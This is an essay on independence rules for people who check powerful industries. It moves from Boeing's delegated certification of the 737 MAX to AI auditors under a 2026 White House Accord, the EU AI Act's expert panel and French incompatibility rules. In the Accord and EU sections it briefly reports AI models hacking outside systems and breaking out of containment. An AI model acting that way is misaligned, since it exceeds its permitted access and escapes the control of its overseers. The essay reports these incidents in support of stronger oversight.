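The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set it off and the pilots could not recover. After an 18-month investigation, staff of the Democratic majority on the House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Transportation Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

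Boeing did not disclose some of the most important information. In a Boeing simulator, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of the committee's report. No rule required Boeing to share the result. The committee called it "inconceivable and inexcusable" that the company had not, and wanted disclosure to be mandatory.

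The committee also documented several cases in which authorised representatives themselves did not tell the FAA things that might have made the MAX safer. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing but not with the agency, and the design did not change enough. The representative had the expertise that delegation is supposed to supply and had asked the right question, but the FAA could not act because it did not know about the concerns.

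Delegation does not explain every failure to inform the FAA. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them. The pilots were dealing with the FAA on Boeing's behalf, which any manufacturer's staff would have to do even if the FAA made every finding itself.

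#### Pressure on the representatives

Boeing surveyed its representatives about pressure in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the first MAX. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The survey also covered work on Boeing's other aircraft, and people who had felt pressure may have been more eager to reply, or more afraid to. It does not show whether anyone signed a finding they believed was wrong. Still, Boeing commissioned the survey itself and had no reason to exaggerate this kind of result.

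The FAA's own inquiries also found signs of undue pressure on unit members. The agency sent Boeing letters of investigation about the issue in June 2019 and March 2020, Claims Journal (2020) reported. In August 2020 it proposed penalties of $1.25 million, alleging that managers from outside the unit had put pressure on its members at the South Carolina factory that builds the 787. A year later the FAA questioned a small sample of Boeing's unit members, and 35% described problems such as pressure or difficulty in being open with the agency. The sample was too small to show how common the problem was, but members reported it more than two years after the second crash, when Boeing's managers had good reason to be careful.

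#### Pressure on the FAA

Full-time public officials also gave way to Boeing. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). An incompatibility rule would not have covered these managers, because they had no second employer. The FAA relied on Boeing for information and most of the labour, and had long been used to working with the company. A ban on double roles would have removed only one of the ways Boeing could influence the outcome.

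### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020. It kept delegation but altered several of the steps.

| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unit members | Boeing chose them under its approved manual | Boeing chooses, but since January 2022 the FAA must approve each new member |
| Contact with the FAA | Mostly through the unit's administrators | The FAA assigns its own specialists as advisers to the members |
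| Interference by managers | The company had to prevent it | It is also unlawful for a supervisor at a maker of large aircraft, with civil penalties |
| Critical design features | The FAA could delegate the findings | It must first check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react |
| Systems like MCAS | The committee found gaps in what Boeing had to disclose | The manufacturer must tell the FAA about systems that act on the controls without a pilot's command |
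| Pay | Boeing | Boeing |

The first two changes restore part of the pre-2009 system, in which the FAA picked the engineers and spoke to them directly. The ban on interference covers harassment, threats, and giving someone other duties that conflict with the certification work. The FAA issued its policy on interference in September 2022, according to its *Certification Reform Efforts*.

The last row of the table matters most to anyone who wants to copy the system. Congress could punish a manager who threatened Keller with dismissal, because someone can report a threat. It is much harder to prove that she got a smaller pay rise than a colleague because she had held up a delivery.

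#### The expert panel

The Act also ordered a review of every manufacturer authorised to design and produce large commercial aircraft, according to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing's Safety Culture* (2024). The ODA Expert Review Panel included people from NASA, the FAA, trade unions, airlines and manufacturers with the same kind of authority, so it was not a group of outsiders hostile to delegation. The Air Current reported that the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and ran seven surveys. The panel also interviewed more than 250 people.

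The expert panel published its report in February 2024, seven weeks after a section of the fuselage blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing had already reorganised the management of its certification unit. The panel thought the new structure reduced opportunities for interference and made unit members' independence clearer to staff. But it found that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough ranking, the order in which the company would send people home in a downturn. According to the finding, reproduced in Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), this potential for retaliation affects how well unit members can do the delegated work.

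Of the panel's 53 recommendations, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA accepted all of them that September in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) and committed to tracking each one until it was complete.

#### Since 2025

The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025, so the system will stay in force until 2028 unless the agency intervenes. In September 2025 the agency proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The 2020 law was written for cases like one of these, in which, according to the FAA, a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had decided the aircraft did not meet the standards.

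The law had made interference illegal well before this happened, but it did not stop the pressure. It may have helped the member resist, and the FAA at least found out. The fine for all the violations together is a small fraction of what an airline pays for one 737 MAX.

Later the same month, the FAA let Boeing's unit resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA's own inspectors had issued all of these certificates since 2019 for the MAX and since 2022 for the 787. Under the new arrangement, the unit and the inspectors take alternate weeks, so the FAA can for the first time regularly compare their results on aircraft from the same factory.

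### The case for letting Boeing's engineers do it

Defenders of delegation argue that the person who best understands a new brake has usually spent years designing brakes, and that manufacturers employ most of these people. An FAA engineer who has never worked on the system would have to rely on the company's explanation anyway. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes giving certification work to manufacturers' employees as nearly universal in the industry.

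Certifying a new airliner also takes thousands of separate findings, most of them routine. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do everything itself. The estimate may be high, because the agency was defending its own practice two weeks after grounding the MAX, but even half of it would have been difficult to get from Congress.

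Defenders of delegation most often cite the safety record, which is weaker evidence than it looks. American airlines had no major fatal crash from February 2009 to January 2025, and manufacturers' staff were making findings for the FAA throughout. But pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance crews deserve much of the credit. The record also leaves out the two accidents that delegation's critics care about, the 737 MAX crashes, because both happened abroad to Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines.

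A better argument comes from the MAX 9 that lost a panel in January 2024. FAA inspectors, not Boeing's unit, were issuing certificates for new MAX aircraft when Boeing delivered that one, and they did not notice the missing bolts. Taking work back from a company does not guarantee that the regulator will do it better. But the case concerns a factory error on a single aircraft, so it has less bearing on who should judge a new design.

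The evidence supports delegating some findings but not all. Delegation failed with MCAS, a new system whose safety depended on an untested assumption about how pilots would respond. The 2020 law now bars the FAA from delegating findings of that kind until it has checked the assumption. Nobody has shown similar harm from the thousands of routine findings that are delegated.

### AI safety teams and auditors under the White House Accord

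Six AI companies have promised to set up checks on themselves that look a little like Boeing's unit. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers:

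1. Controls that monitor what a model can do, and how it behaves, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

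The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The companies agreed that by 31 December each would form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold the first meeting of the board committee by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, and a company could meet the December requirement to hire one by signing a contract.

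#### How independent each has to be

| | Boeing unit member | AI company's internal team | External auditor under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Boeing, with the FAA's approval | The company | The company |
| Who pays | Boeing | The company | The company, presumably |
| Who receives the findings | Boeing's unit and the FAA | The board committee | The board committee |
| Independence required | No interference by managers, on pain of a fine | None | "Independent", without a definition |
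| Standard to check against | Published FAA regulations | The company's own controls | The company's own controls |

Unlike a Boeing unit member, an engineer on the internal team holds only one post, because her conclusions do not count as the government's. Her work is a form of quality control, and nobody expects a quality inspector to be independent of the factory. Her lack of independence would become a problem if officials came to rely on her reports instead of running their own tests. That could happen without any formal delegation, because the US testing centre has so little money of its own.

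An AI safety engineer would be worse placed than Keller in one respect. Since the 2020 law, a Boeing unit member has had an FAA adviser to call. An AI safety engineer's concerns go up to the board committee, and Mascellino describes no provision for passing them on to the government. The House investigators had criticised the same pattern at Boeing, where a concern that a representative raised in 2016 stayed within the company. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu mentions the report alongside the Accord.

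The Accord requires the auditor to be independent but does not define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also does not say who is qualified to audit or how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the examples of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them, and a firm that agrees to examine so little that its favourable report means almost nothing. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business with a developer before they start, publish the limits of each assessment and submit their work to outside review.

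Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and stricter rules would keep out cheaper competitors. A second auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), openly arguing that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Their commercial interest does not make them wrong. An auditor who depends on the client for the next contract has the same worry as Keller has about her next pay rise, and auditors have had decades to see what that dependence does to their profession.

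Barring firms from auditing controls they helped design would apply an incompatibility rule to firms instead of people. Developers could easily comply by hiring one firm to build the controls and another to check them. The ban would not address the conflict of interest created by the developer paying its auditor. For that, someone other than the developer would have to choose the auditor or pay for the work.

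#### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic had already announced something closer to the Boeing model. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a partnership in which evaluators will work inside Anthropic with about as much access as an employee. They will be able to watch models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. The consulting firm Accenture will lead the work through Faculty, its specialist AI business.

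Accenture employs the evaluators, so Anthropic does not decide their pay or their place in a furlough ranking. The panel's main complaint about Boeing would therefore not apply to them individually, but it could apply to Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, and Accenture earns part of its revenue by helping businesses use AI. A harsh report on a leading model might cost Accenture more than the evaluation work brings in.

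Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Keller's task is easier because she can look up the regulation for brakes, and so can anyone who doubts her finding. The nearest American equivalent for AI models, a White House framework for evaluating them, was still private in the summer of 2026. The White House had gone through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics had warned that officials might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start.

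#### Evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Evaluators under the bill would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety campaigners thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic admitted that a passage on overriding state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

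There are reasonable arguments against requiring licences at first. Few people can test a frontier model well, and a licensing office would have to decide who qualifies before anyone has agreed on what a good test is. It might also favour large audit firms over small research groups that know more about the models.

But a regulator can also take a licence away. The FAA could stop Boeing's unit from issuing certificates for the MAX because the unit's authority came from the FAA. Under the draft bill, an evaluator who had been lenient with a developer could lose a client or a reputation, but would have no licence to lose. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. A finding that the model did not yet meet the standard, like the one the Boeing unit member made about a single 737, would not be enough to hold back a release.

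## The EU requirement that AI experts be independent of AI providers

The White House Accord requires AI companies to hire an "independent" auditor but doesn't define the word. The EU has defined it in law for a panel of 60 outside experts who help the EU AI Office enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Nobody may work for an AI provider while sitting on the panel. This rule keeps the companies' employees from helping to check the companies. It isn't meant to limit workload, since the experts serve part-time.

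### Who counts as independent

Article 68 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 68*, requires each expert to show "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". An Anthropic engineer therefore cannot sit on the EU panel at all, even to judge OpenAI. The American look-back rule is narrower and would probably have let Collin Burns test the models of Anthropic's rivals.

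"Provider" covers far more than the frontier developers. The Act uses it for anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and then puts it on the market or into use under their own name, even free of charge. A firm whose only AI product is a program for sorting job applications is a provider. A university that runs its own chatbot for students probably is too, and a strict reading of the independence requirement would then exclude its professors, which nobody seems to have intended.

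Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires that an expert be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with" an AI provider during the two-year term, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The last clause seems to limit the ban to ties that could have that effect. Without it, a paid ChatGPT subscription would disqualify someone, because it is a contract with OpenAI.

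The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) left that clause out. It also applied the ban from the day of application, which made the incompatibility almost an ineligibility. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026. An engineer at an AI developer would have had to resign more than eight months before learning whether she had a seat. Under the regulation alone, she could have waited for the result and resigned before her term began.

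### Grants, shares and old jobs

The ban covers only current jobs and contracts. For other ties, the Commission relies on a declaration of interests that every candidate must file. Candidates must report jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, seats on decision-making or advisory bodies, research funding and expert testimony from the past five years. They must also report current investments, patents and the interests of close family, meaning a spouse or registered partner, children and parents. Siblings are not on that list, although a final question covers anything else that could seem to undermine the candidate's independence.

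| Candidate | May the person sit? | What the person must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on unpaid leave from a developer | No, because she is still an employee | The job |
| Consultant who advises a developer | No, if the contract could affect independence | Any consultancy in the past five years |
| University researcher whose laboratory has a company grant | Probably, if the university signed the contract | Support in the past five years, including to the institution |
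| Holder of €50,000 of shares in a developer | Yes, unless the Commission objects | Holdings above €10,000 in one company, or 5% of its votes |
| Engineer who left a developer last year | Yes, unless the Commission objects | Any job in the past five years |

Whether the ban covers a researcher depends largely on who signs the contract. Companies usually make grants to the university, so a professor whose whole laboratory is funded by Google may have no contract with Google herself. The grant could influence her more than a small consultancy fee would, but only the fee clearly falls under the ban.

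A consultant could similarly avoid the wording by having her own firm sign the contract, because Article 10, unlike the French article on members of parliament who run companies, does not mention intermediaries. The Commission would then have to argue that she fails the general duty to be independent, though it would probably win.

The same question arises for people who test models professionally. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, co-founded Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Such testing can create a contract between the testing organisation and the developer, but not between the developer and each of the organisation's employees. Excluding everyone who works for an organisation with such a contract would rule out many of the people outside AI companies who have examined frontier models closely.

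Former employees face no waiting period. Miles Brundage, another member, left OpenAI in October 2024, more than a year and a half before his appointment, so the American one-year rule would no longer have restricted him either. But the EU regulation would also have allowed the appointment of someone who left a developer the day before applying, leaving the Commission to decide whether the old job was a problem.

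The most surprising omission is a ban on holding shares. Unlike Ian Hogarth at the UK AI Security Institute, an expert on the EU panel may keep a stake in a developer if the Commission considers it harmless after seeing the expert's declaration. Former employees of AI companies often own shares worth far more than €10,000.

### When a conflict appears

A candidate who declares an interest can still be appointed. Commission officials decide whether the interest amounts to a conflict, which the call defines as an interest that may compromise the person's ability to act independently, or that others may reasonably think compromises it. If they find a conflict, they either refuse the appointment or make it with restrictions. They can keep the expert out of certain meetings, stop him or her from helping to draft an opinion, or require abstention from a discussion or vote. The EU therefore uses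 incompatibility for jobs and contracts and recusal for most other ties.

Experts must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change. The AI Office may dismiss an expert who joins a developer during the term, but it is not required to. If it does, the Commission appoints a replacement from a reserve list. The regulation sets no deadline like the thirty days for French deputies.

The same officials also have to find out about the change. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, run the panel's secretariat, which identifies and manages conflicts of interest. When choosing members, the AI Office checked applications against public information such as publications. The Commission publishes each member's declaration on its website while the member serves, but asks search engines not to list it.

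The regulation does not restrict where experts work after their term, so an expert who had read one developer's safety documents could join a competitor the next day. The expert would still have to keep confidential information secret, because under the EU treaties that duty continues after the term ends.

### What the panel can set in motion

The panel cannot give orders to a company. It can prompt the Commission to use its own powers, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains:

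- **Qualified alert.** The panel warns the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the conditions for the Act's "systemic risk" category, which carries extra duties. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand documents, evaluate the model or require changes.
- **Information request.** The expert leading a task, called the rapporteur, asks the Commission to demand documents from a developer. At least a third of the members must agree, and the AI Office can refuse. Only the rapporteur and the task's other contributors see the documents.
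- **Evaluation.** The Commission can appoint experts from the panel to test a model on its behalf.

Recusing experts with ties to a company could make it harder for the panel to issue an alert about that company. The regulation requires an alert to have the support of "at least a simple majority of the members", which on a panel of 60 appears to mean 31 votes. If ten members abstained because of ties to the developer, the alert would still need 31 of the other 50 votes, or 62%. The panel's rules of procedure can adjust how it votes, but replacing a conflicted member avoids the problem.

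The panel's advice is influential partly because the AI Office has few staff. Days before the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every case in which a model had broken out of containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and describe what they had changed since. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November to plan its work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation,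 loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Without the independence rule, an OpenAI employee could have helped write the questions to OpenAI, and a Google employee could have helped investigate two of Google's competitors.

### The members and their critics

According to the European Commission, most of the 60 experts work at universities, and the others work at public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society groups. Members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, is a member. Ten members belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Nobody appears to have publicly challenged any member's company ties since the appointments.

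In September 2024 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, wrote to the European Commission that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) objects to the AI Act's instruction that the AI Office should "actively manage" conflicts of interest, and quotes a former American safety regulator's view that they must be eliminated. It suggests that experts with conflicts could join the Act's Advisory Forum instead of the panel.

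The letter also warns that AI companies could get decisions overturned in court if the panel is not impartial, and cites a pharmaceuticals case from March 2024 in which such a challenge succeeded. A developer facing a large fine would have a strong incentive to search the experts' declarations for a tie to a competitor. A strict rule therefore also protects the Commission's decisions from legal challenge.

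Zenner (2025), who advises a member of the European Parliament and worked on the AI Act negotiations, takes the opposing view in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. He points out that the best people in the field often have research grants, policy work or contracts to attack models and find their weaknesses. He argues that these ties need not matter if enough members have none and the panel is impartial as a group.

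That argument works better for a vote of all 60 members than for the panel's detailed work. A rapporteur and two contributors usually handle a task, and only they see a developer's documents. If one of the three depends on that developer, the other 57 members can do little about it. But ICCL's standard would be hard to meet, because few large computer science departments have gone five years without any money from an AI company. Allowing people with grants on the panel but keeping them off tasks that involve their funders is a reasonable compromise, provided the secretariat applies the rule strictly.

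Zenner objected more strongly to the nationality quotas. At least four-fifths of the experts must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which leaves at most 12 seats for everyone else. Eleven of the members appointed in June are nationals of other countries, one short of the limit. Most frontier developers are American, so the quotas may have excluded more people who know their models than the independence rule did.

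### Separate rules for industry advisers and certifiers

The EU does let companies advise on the AI Act, through the Advisory Forum that ICCL mentioned. Its members come from industry, universities and civil society. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that they elected two chairs in November, one for commercial views and one for non-commercial views. The commercial chair is an executive at Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company. France put company executives and independent researchers on the same AI committee, while the EU gives companies a separate body with no role in investigations.

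Article 31 of the AI Act covers organisations rather than individual experts. Some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric systems, may have to be certified by a private organisation called a notified body before they go on sale. The notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses and of that company's competitors. Its managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk systems. They also may not do work that could conflict with their independence, particularly consultancy.

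The consultancy ban addresses a conflict of interest that the White House Accord leaves open for AI auditors. But the article does not cover payment, and providers may choose their notified body, so certifiers depend on their clients much as company-paid auditors do.

The UN General Assembly chose a looser rule than the EU's for the scientific panel on AI it created in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The founding resolution excludes employees of the UN system but not employees of AI companies. The panel writes scientific assessments and has no power to investigate developers, so the argument that people should not check the companies they work for is weaker there.

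### AI Office officials and the industrial AI envoy

The EU Staff Regulations, which apply to the whole Commission, cover the AI Office's own staff. Staff need permission for any outside work, paid or unpaid, and the Commission can refuse if the work would interfere with their duties or conflict with its interests. They may not keep a financial interest in a company under the Commission's authority if the interest is of a kind or size that might impair their independence. This limit is stricter than the rule for panel members, who may keep shares after declaring them.

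Ruiz must also tell the Commission about any job she plans to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to her last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission may impose conditions or forbid it. This is stricter than American law, which would not stop a CAISI tester from joining a developer. The EU rule's weak point is its deadline, because she may take the job if the Commission does not answer within 30 working days.

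The Commission has been more lenient with a senior adviser. In June 2026, the month the scientific panel began, it made Jim Hagemann Snabe its special envoy for industrial AI. He chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which has a large stake in the AI market. *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) also lists his seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment for data centres, and the investment fund Temasek. He had suspended his membership of advisory boards at Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai.

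Four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke Snabe's appointment. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) records a case on whether the Commission followed those regulations and its own rules on special advisers. In the week after the Ombudsman published it, Snabe presented his plans to the AI Board, where member states' representatives meet.

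His company posts would almost certainly have kept him off the scientific panel, since Siemens sells AI systems. The Commission can fairly say that he promotes the use of AI in industry and does not investigate developers. But his advice can affect which industries and technologies the EU supports, and Siemens has an interest in nearly all of them. Suspending the two advisory posts did not address that conflict, and he can return to them when he stops being envoy.

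## Which French rules would fit AI company staff with oversight roles

The rule on French tax officials would fit AI oversight best, because it bars people according to the work they do. The ban on deputies serving as mayors would fit less well, because it relies on a fixed list of offices and makes people give up the older of two posts, which for an AI expert would often be a private job. Neither rule covers shares, past employers or job offers.

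### Who may not hold both posts

The ban on deputies serving as mayors names every forbidden office. Such a list needs offices with settled names and a basis in law, as mayors have, but many AI oversight posts lack one or both. The commerce secretary created CAISI, the US testing centre, in its present form, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and a draft bill in June 2026 proposed to write it into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which one of the draft's sponsors introduced in July, would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the power to license AI evaluators. A list written in June would have left that post out. Still, a short list suits the few offices that matter most, because a company executive offered one can tell at once whether the rule applies.

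The rule on tax officials describes the work, so it still applies when names change. AI oversight work is about as easy to describe. It includes testing models, demanding documents from developers, proposing fines and licensing evaluators. But there is no court like the French ones to decide which AI oversight jobs count. When Matt Clifford wanted to combine his role at ARIA with one at Anthropic, the department responsible for ARIA decided whether he could. A rule based on function would need a decision-maker outside the oversight body and its parent department, perhaps an ethics authority like France's HATVP.

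The territorial limits of the French rules are the hardest part to apply to AI companies. A tax official barred from office in one commune may be mayor of the next, which works because there are many communes and they are not rivals. The AI equivalent of a commune would be a developer, or one of its models. An engineer from Google DeepMind could then work at a testing centre as long as she tested no Google models.

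The few frontier developers are rivals, so an employee of one who held an oversight post would be judging her employer's competitors and seeing their models before release. A testing body could set up a separate team for each developer, but the EU AI Office, for one, has few staff to divide.

A limit by company makes more sense for people from outside the frontier industry. The EU's scientific panel, for example, probably excludes the staff of a bank that builds its own loan-scoring program. Under a limit by company, a data scientist from the bank could help test OpenAI's models and would be barred only from checking the bank's own program.

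The ban on French tax officials also widens with rank. In AI oversight, a ban on company jobs ought to cover every grade, since even a junior tester sees confidential models. Rank is more useful for setting rules on weaker ties, such as a relative's job. A junior tester whose brother works at Anthropic can leave Anthropic's tests to a colleague, but a director with the same tie would still supervise that colleague. Public bodies already have grades and reporting lines, so this French idea would be easy to copy.

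Extending a ban to couples, as France does for mayors and accountants, requires a reliable record of relationships. The declarations that EU panel members file would provide one for spouses and registered partners. For private evaluators, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) supports a milder rule, under which anyone who directly holds shares in a company, or has a close relative who does, should stay out of its evaluation. For most staff, this is fairer than making a tester lose her job over her husband's career.

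### Which post ends, and when

A deadline like the French deputies' thirty days needs a public starting date and someone to monitor it, and nobody monitored Harold Huwart's. For deputies, the election provides the starting date. For an appointed official, it could be the day they start work for a developer, but the oversight body may not know that date unless the law requires the official to declare it.

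Most new appointees would not need the thirty days, because a minister who hires an engineer from an AI developer can set the start date after the engineer has resigned. The period is useful when someone already in a public post takes a company job and the public body needs a handover. But thirty days is long enough to read a rival company's safety documents, so the official should do no oversight work in that time. The French rule has no such suspension, so a deputy who becomes mayor may do both jobs until the deadline.

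A post can be lost automatically only if some authority has the power to end it. A government cannot easily end a job at Anthropic, so the public post would have to lapse, regardless of which post the person took first. The law would also have to cover work the person did after the deadline. The Assemblée nationale could backdate the arrival of Huwart's substitute, but a testing body could not pretend that someone else had run a test, so a colleague would have to repeat any test run in that period.

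The French ban also limits deputies to their parliamentary allowance until the incompatibility ends. The state controls both sources of pay in that case, but it does not control what an AI developer pays its staff, and salary may be the smaller part of that. Suppose an engineer earns $200,000 a year from a developer and also receives 1,000 shares a quarter, worth $300 each. If a rule stopped only her salary for thirty days, she would lose about $16,700 but still receive $300,000 if a quarterly delivery of shares fell in the same month. The rule would have to count shares, including those promised but not yet delivered, and make refusing them a condition of keeping the public post. By contrast, the US government lets managers on its Tech Force go on receiving their shares.

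### Seven people and the rules that would cover them

The table applies the incompatibility rules to seven hypothetical people. The closed list covers the head and board members of a national testing body. The function rule covers anyone who works for a developer while testing or regulating AI models, or formally advising those who do. The company rule covers the same people, but only when their oversight work concerns their own employer, just as the French territorial limit applies only to certain communes. The couples rule covers spouses and civil partners.

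| Person | Closed list | Function rule | Company rule | Couples rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's employee who chairs a public research funder | Only if lawmakers add the funder | No, since she judges no models | No | No |
| An engineer on loan to the testing body, whom the developer still pays | No, since he has no top post | Yes | Only for tests of his employer's models | No |
| A tester who left a developer and kept her shares | No | No | No | No |
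| A member of an expert panel who is also a paid adviser to a developer | Only if lawmakers add the panel | Yes, if "working for" includes consultancy | Only when the panel deals with that developer | No |
| A developer's safety assessor whose findings a regulator accepts | No | Yes, if accepted findings count as regulating | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| A tester whose partner works at a developer | No | No | No | Yes, if they are married or civil partners |
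| A tester with a job offer from a developer | No | No | No | No |

The rules on deadlines, automatic loss and pay affect only people covered by an incompatibility rule. No such rule covers all seven, and none covers the tester with shares or the tester with the job offer.

**The chair of the research funder** has Clifford's conflict. Lawmakers could widen the function rule to cover funding, but the rule would then bar company staff from the boards of many universities and charities. Naming a few large funders would be simpler.

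The seconded engineer fits the function rule most closely, because he holds two posts and one exists partly to check the other. Unpaid leave would not solve the problem if he means to return to the developer. The testing body could hire him outright or borrow someone from a university.

A tester who kept shares in her old employer has no second job to leave, so she needs to sell the shares, as Ian Hogarth did before overseeing AI safety in Britain. A sale may be difficult if the developer is not publicly traded and controls when staff can sell. Hogarth's terms partly address this by fixing his gain at the shares' value on the day he took office. If she cannot sell, she could promise to give up any later gain. A look-back rule would separately cover her past employment.

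The rule's wording matters for company roles as well as public posts. A rule that covers only employees would miss the panel adviser, although the developer may pay her more for ten days' advice than the panel pays her in a year.

**The safety assessor** is like the Boeing engineers who certify aircraft. Applying the function rule to her would stop the regulator from relying on company staff, whom it may not be able to do without. Protecting her from her managers would be more realistic. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, is one possible model. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a trust holds the members' contracts instead of Meta, and separate trustees must agree before a contract ends. A similar trust could employ a developer's assessors, so that no manager could cut their pay. The weakness of this model is that the Board's trust still depends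 on Meta for money.

Regulators could also prefer assessors from outside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators who work inside developers, recommends that they keep full control over what they write, avoid significant commercial ties, and accept no payment that depends on the result. It also discusses rotating evaluators to keep them from growing too close to the developer, but each new evaluator would then have to learn the company's systems.

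A tester whose partner works at an AI developer can usually recuse herself from testing that developer's models, but a director in the same position could not. The French wording would treat the tester differently depending on whether the couple had married, although marriage has little to do with her conflict of interest.

A tester with a job offer from an AI company does not yet hold a second post, but she already has a reason to please the company. When an official is negotiating for a job with an organisation, section 208 of the US criminal code treats that organisation's finances as the official's own, so the official must stay out of matters that affect them. A good rule would also make the tester report the offer, so that her managers know to reassign the work.

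### A model clause

A law could combine the function rule with a short list and make the public post the one that lapses:

1. Nobody may do oversight work for a public body while working for an AI developer.
2. Oversight work means testing, investigating or regulating AI models, licensing those who evaluate them, or formally advising on any of these. It includes every post on a published list, which ministers may lengthen but only parliament may shorten.
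3. A person works for a developer if the developer, or anyone acting for it, employs or pays them, has them on leave, or owes them shares or a job.
4. A new appointee must end such work before starting. An official who takes it up must do no oversight work from that day. If the official still holds both posts after thirty days, the public post ends.
5. The public body publishes its staff's outside posts, and an independent ethics authority checks them and decides disputes.

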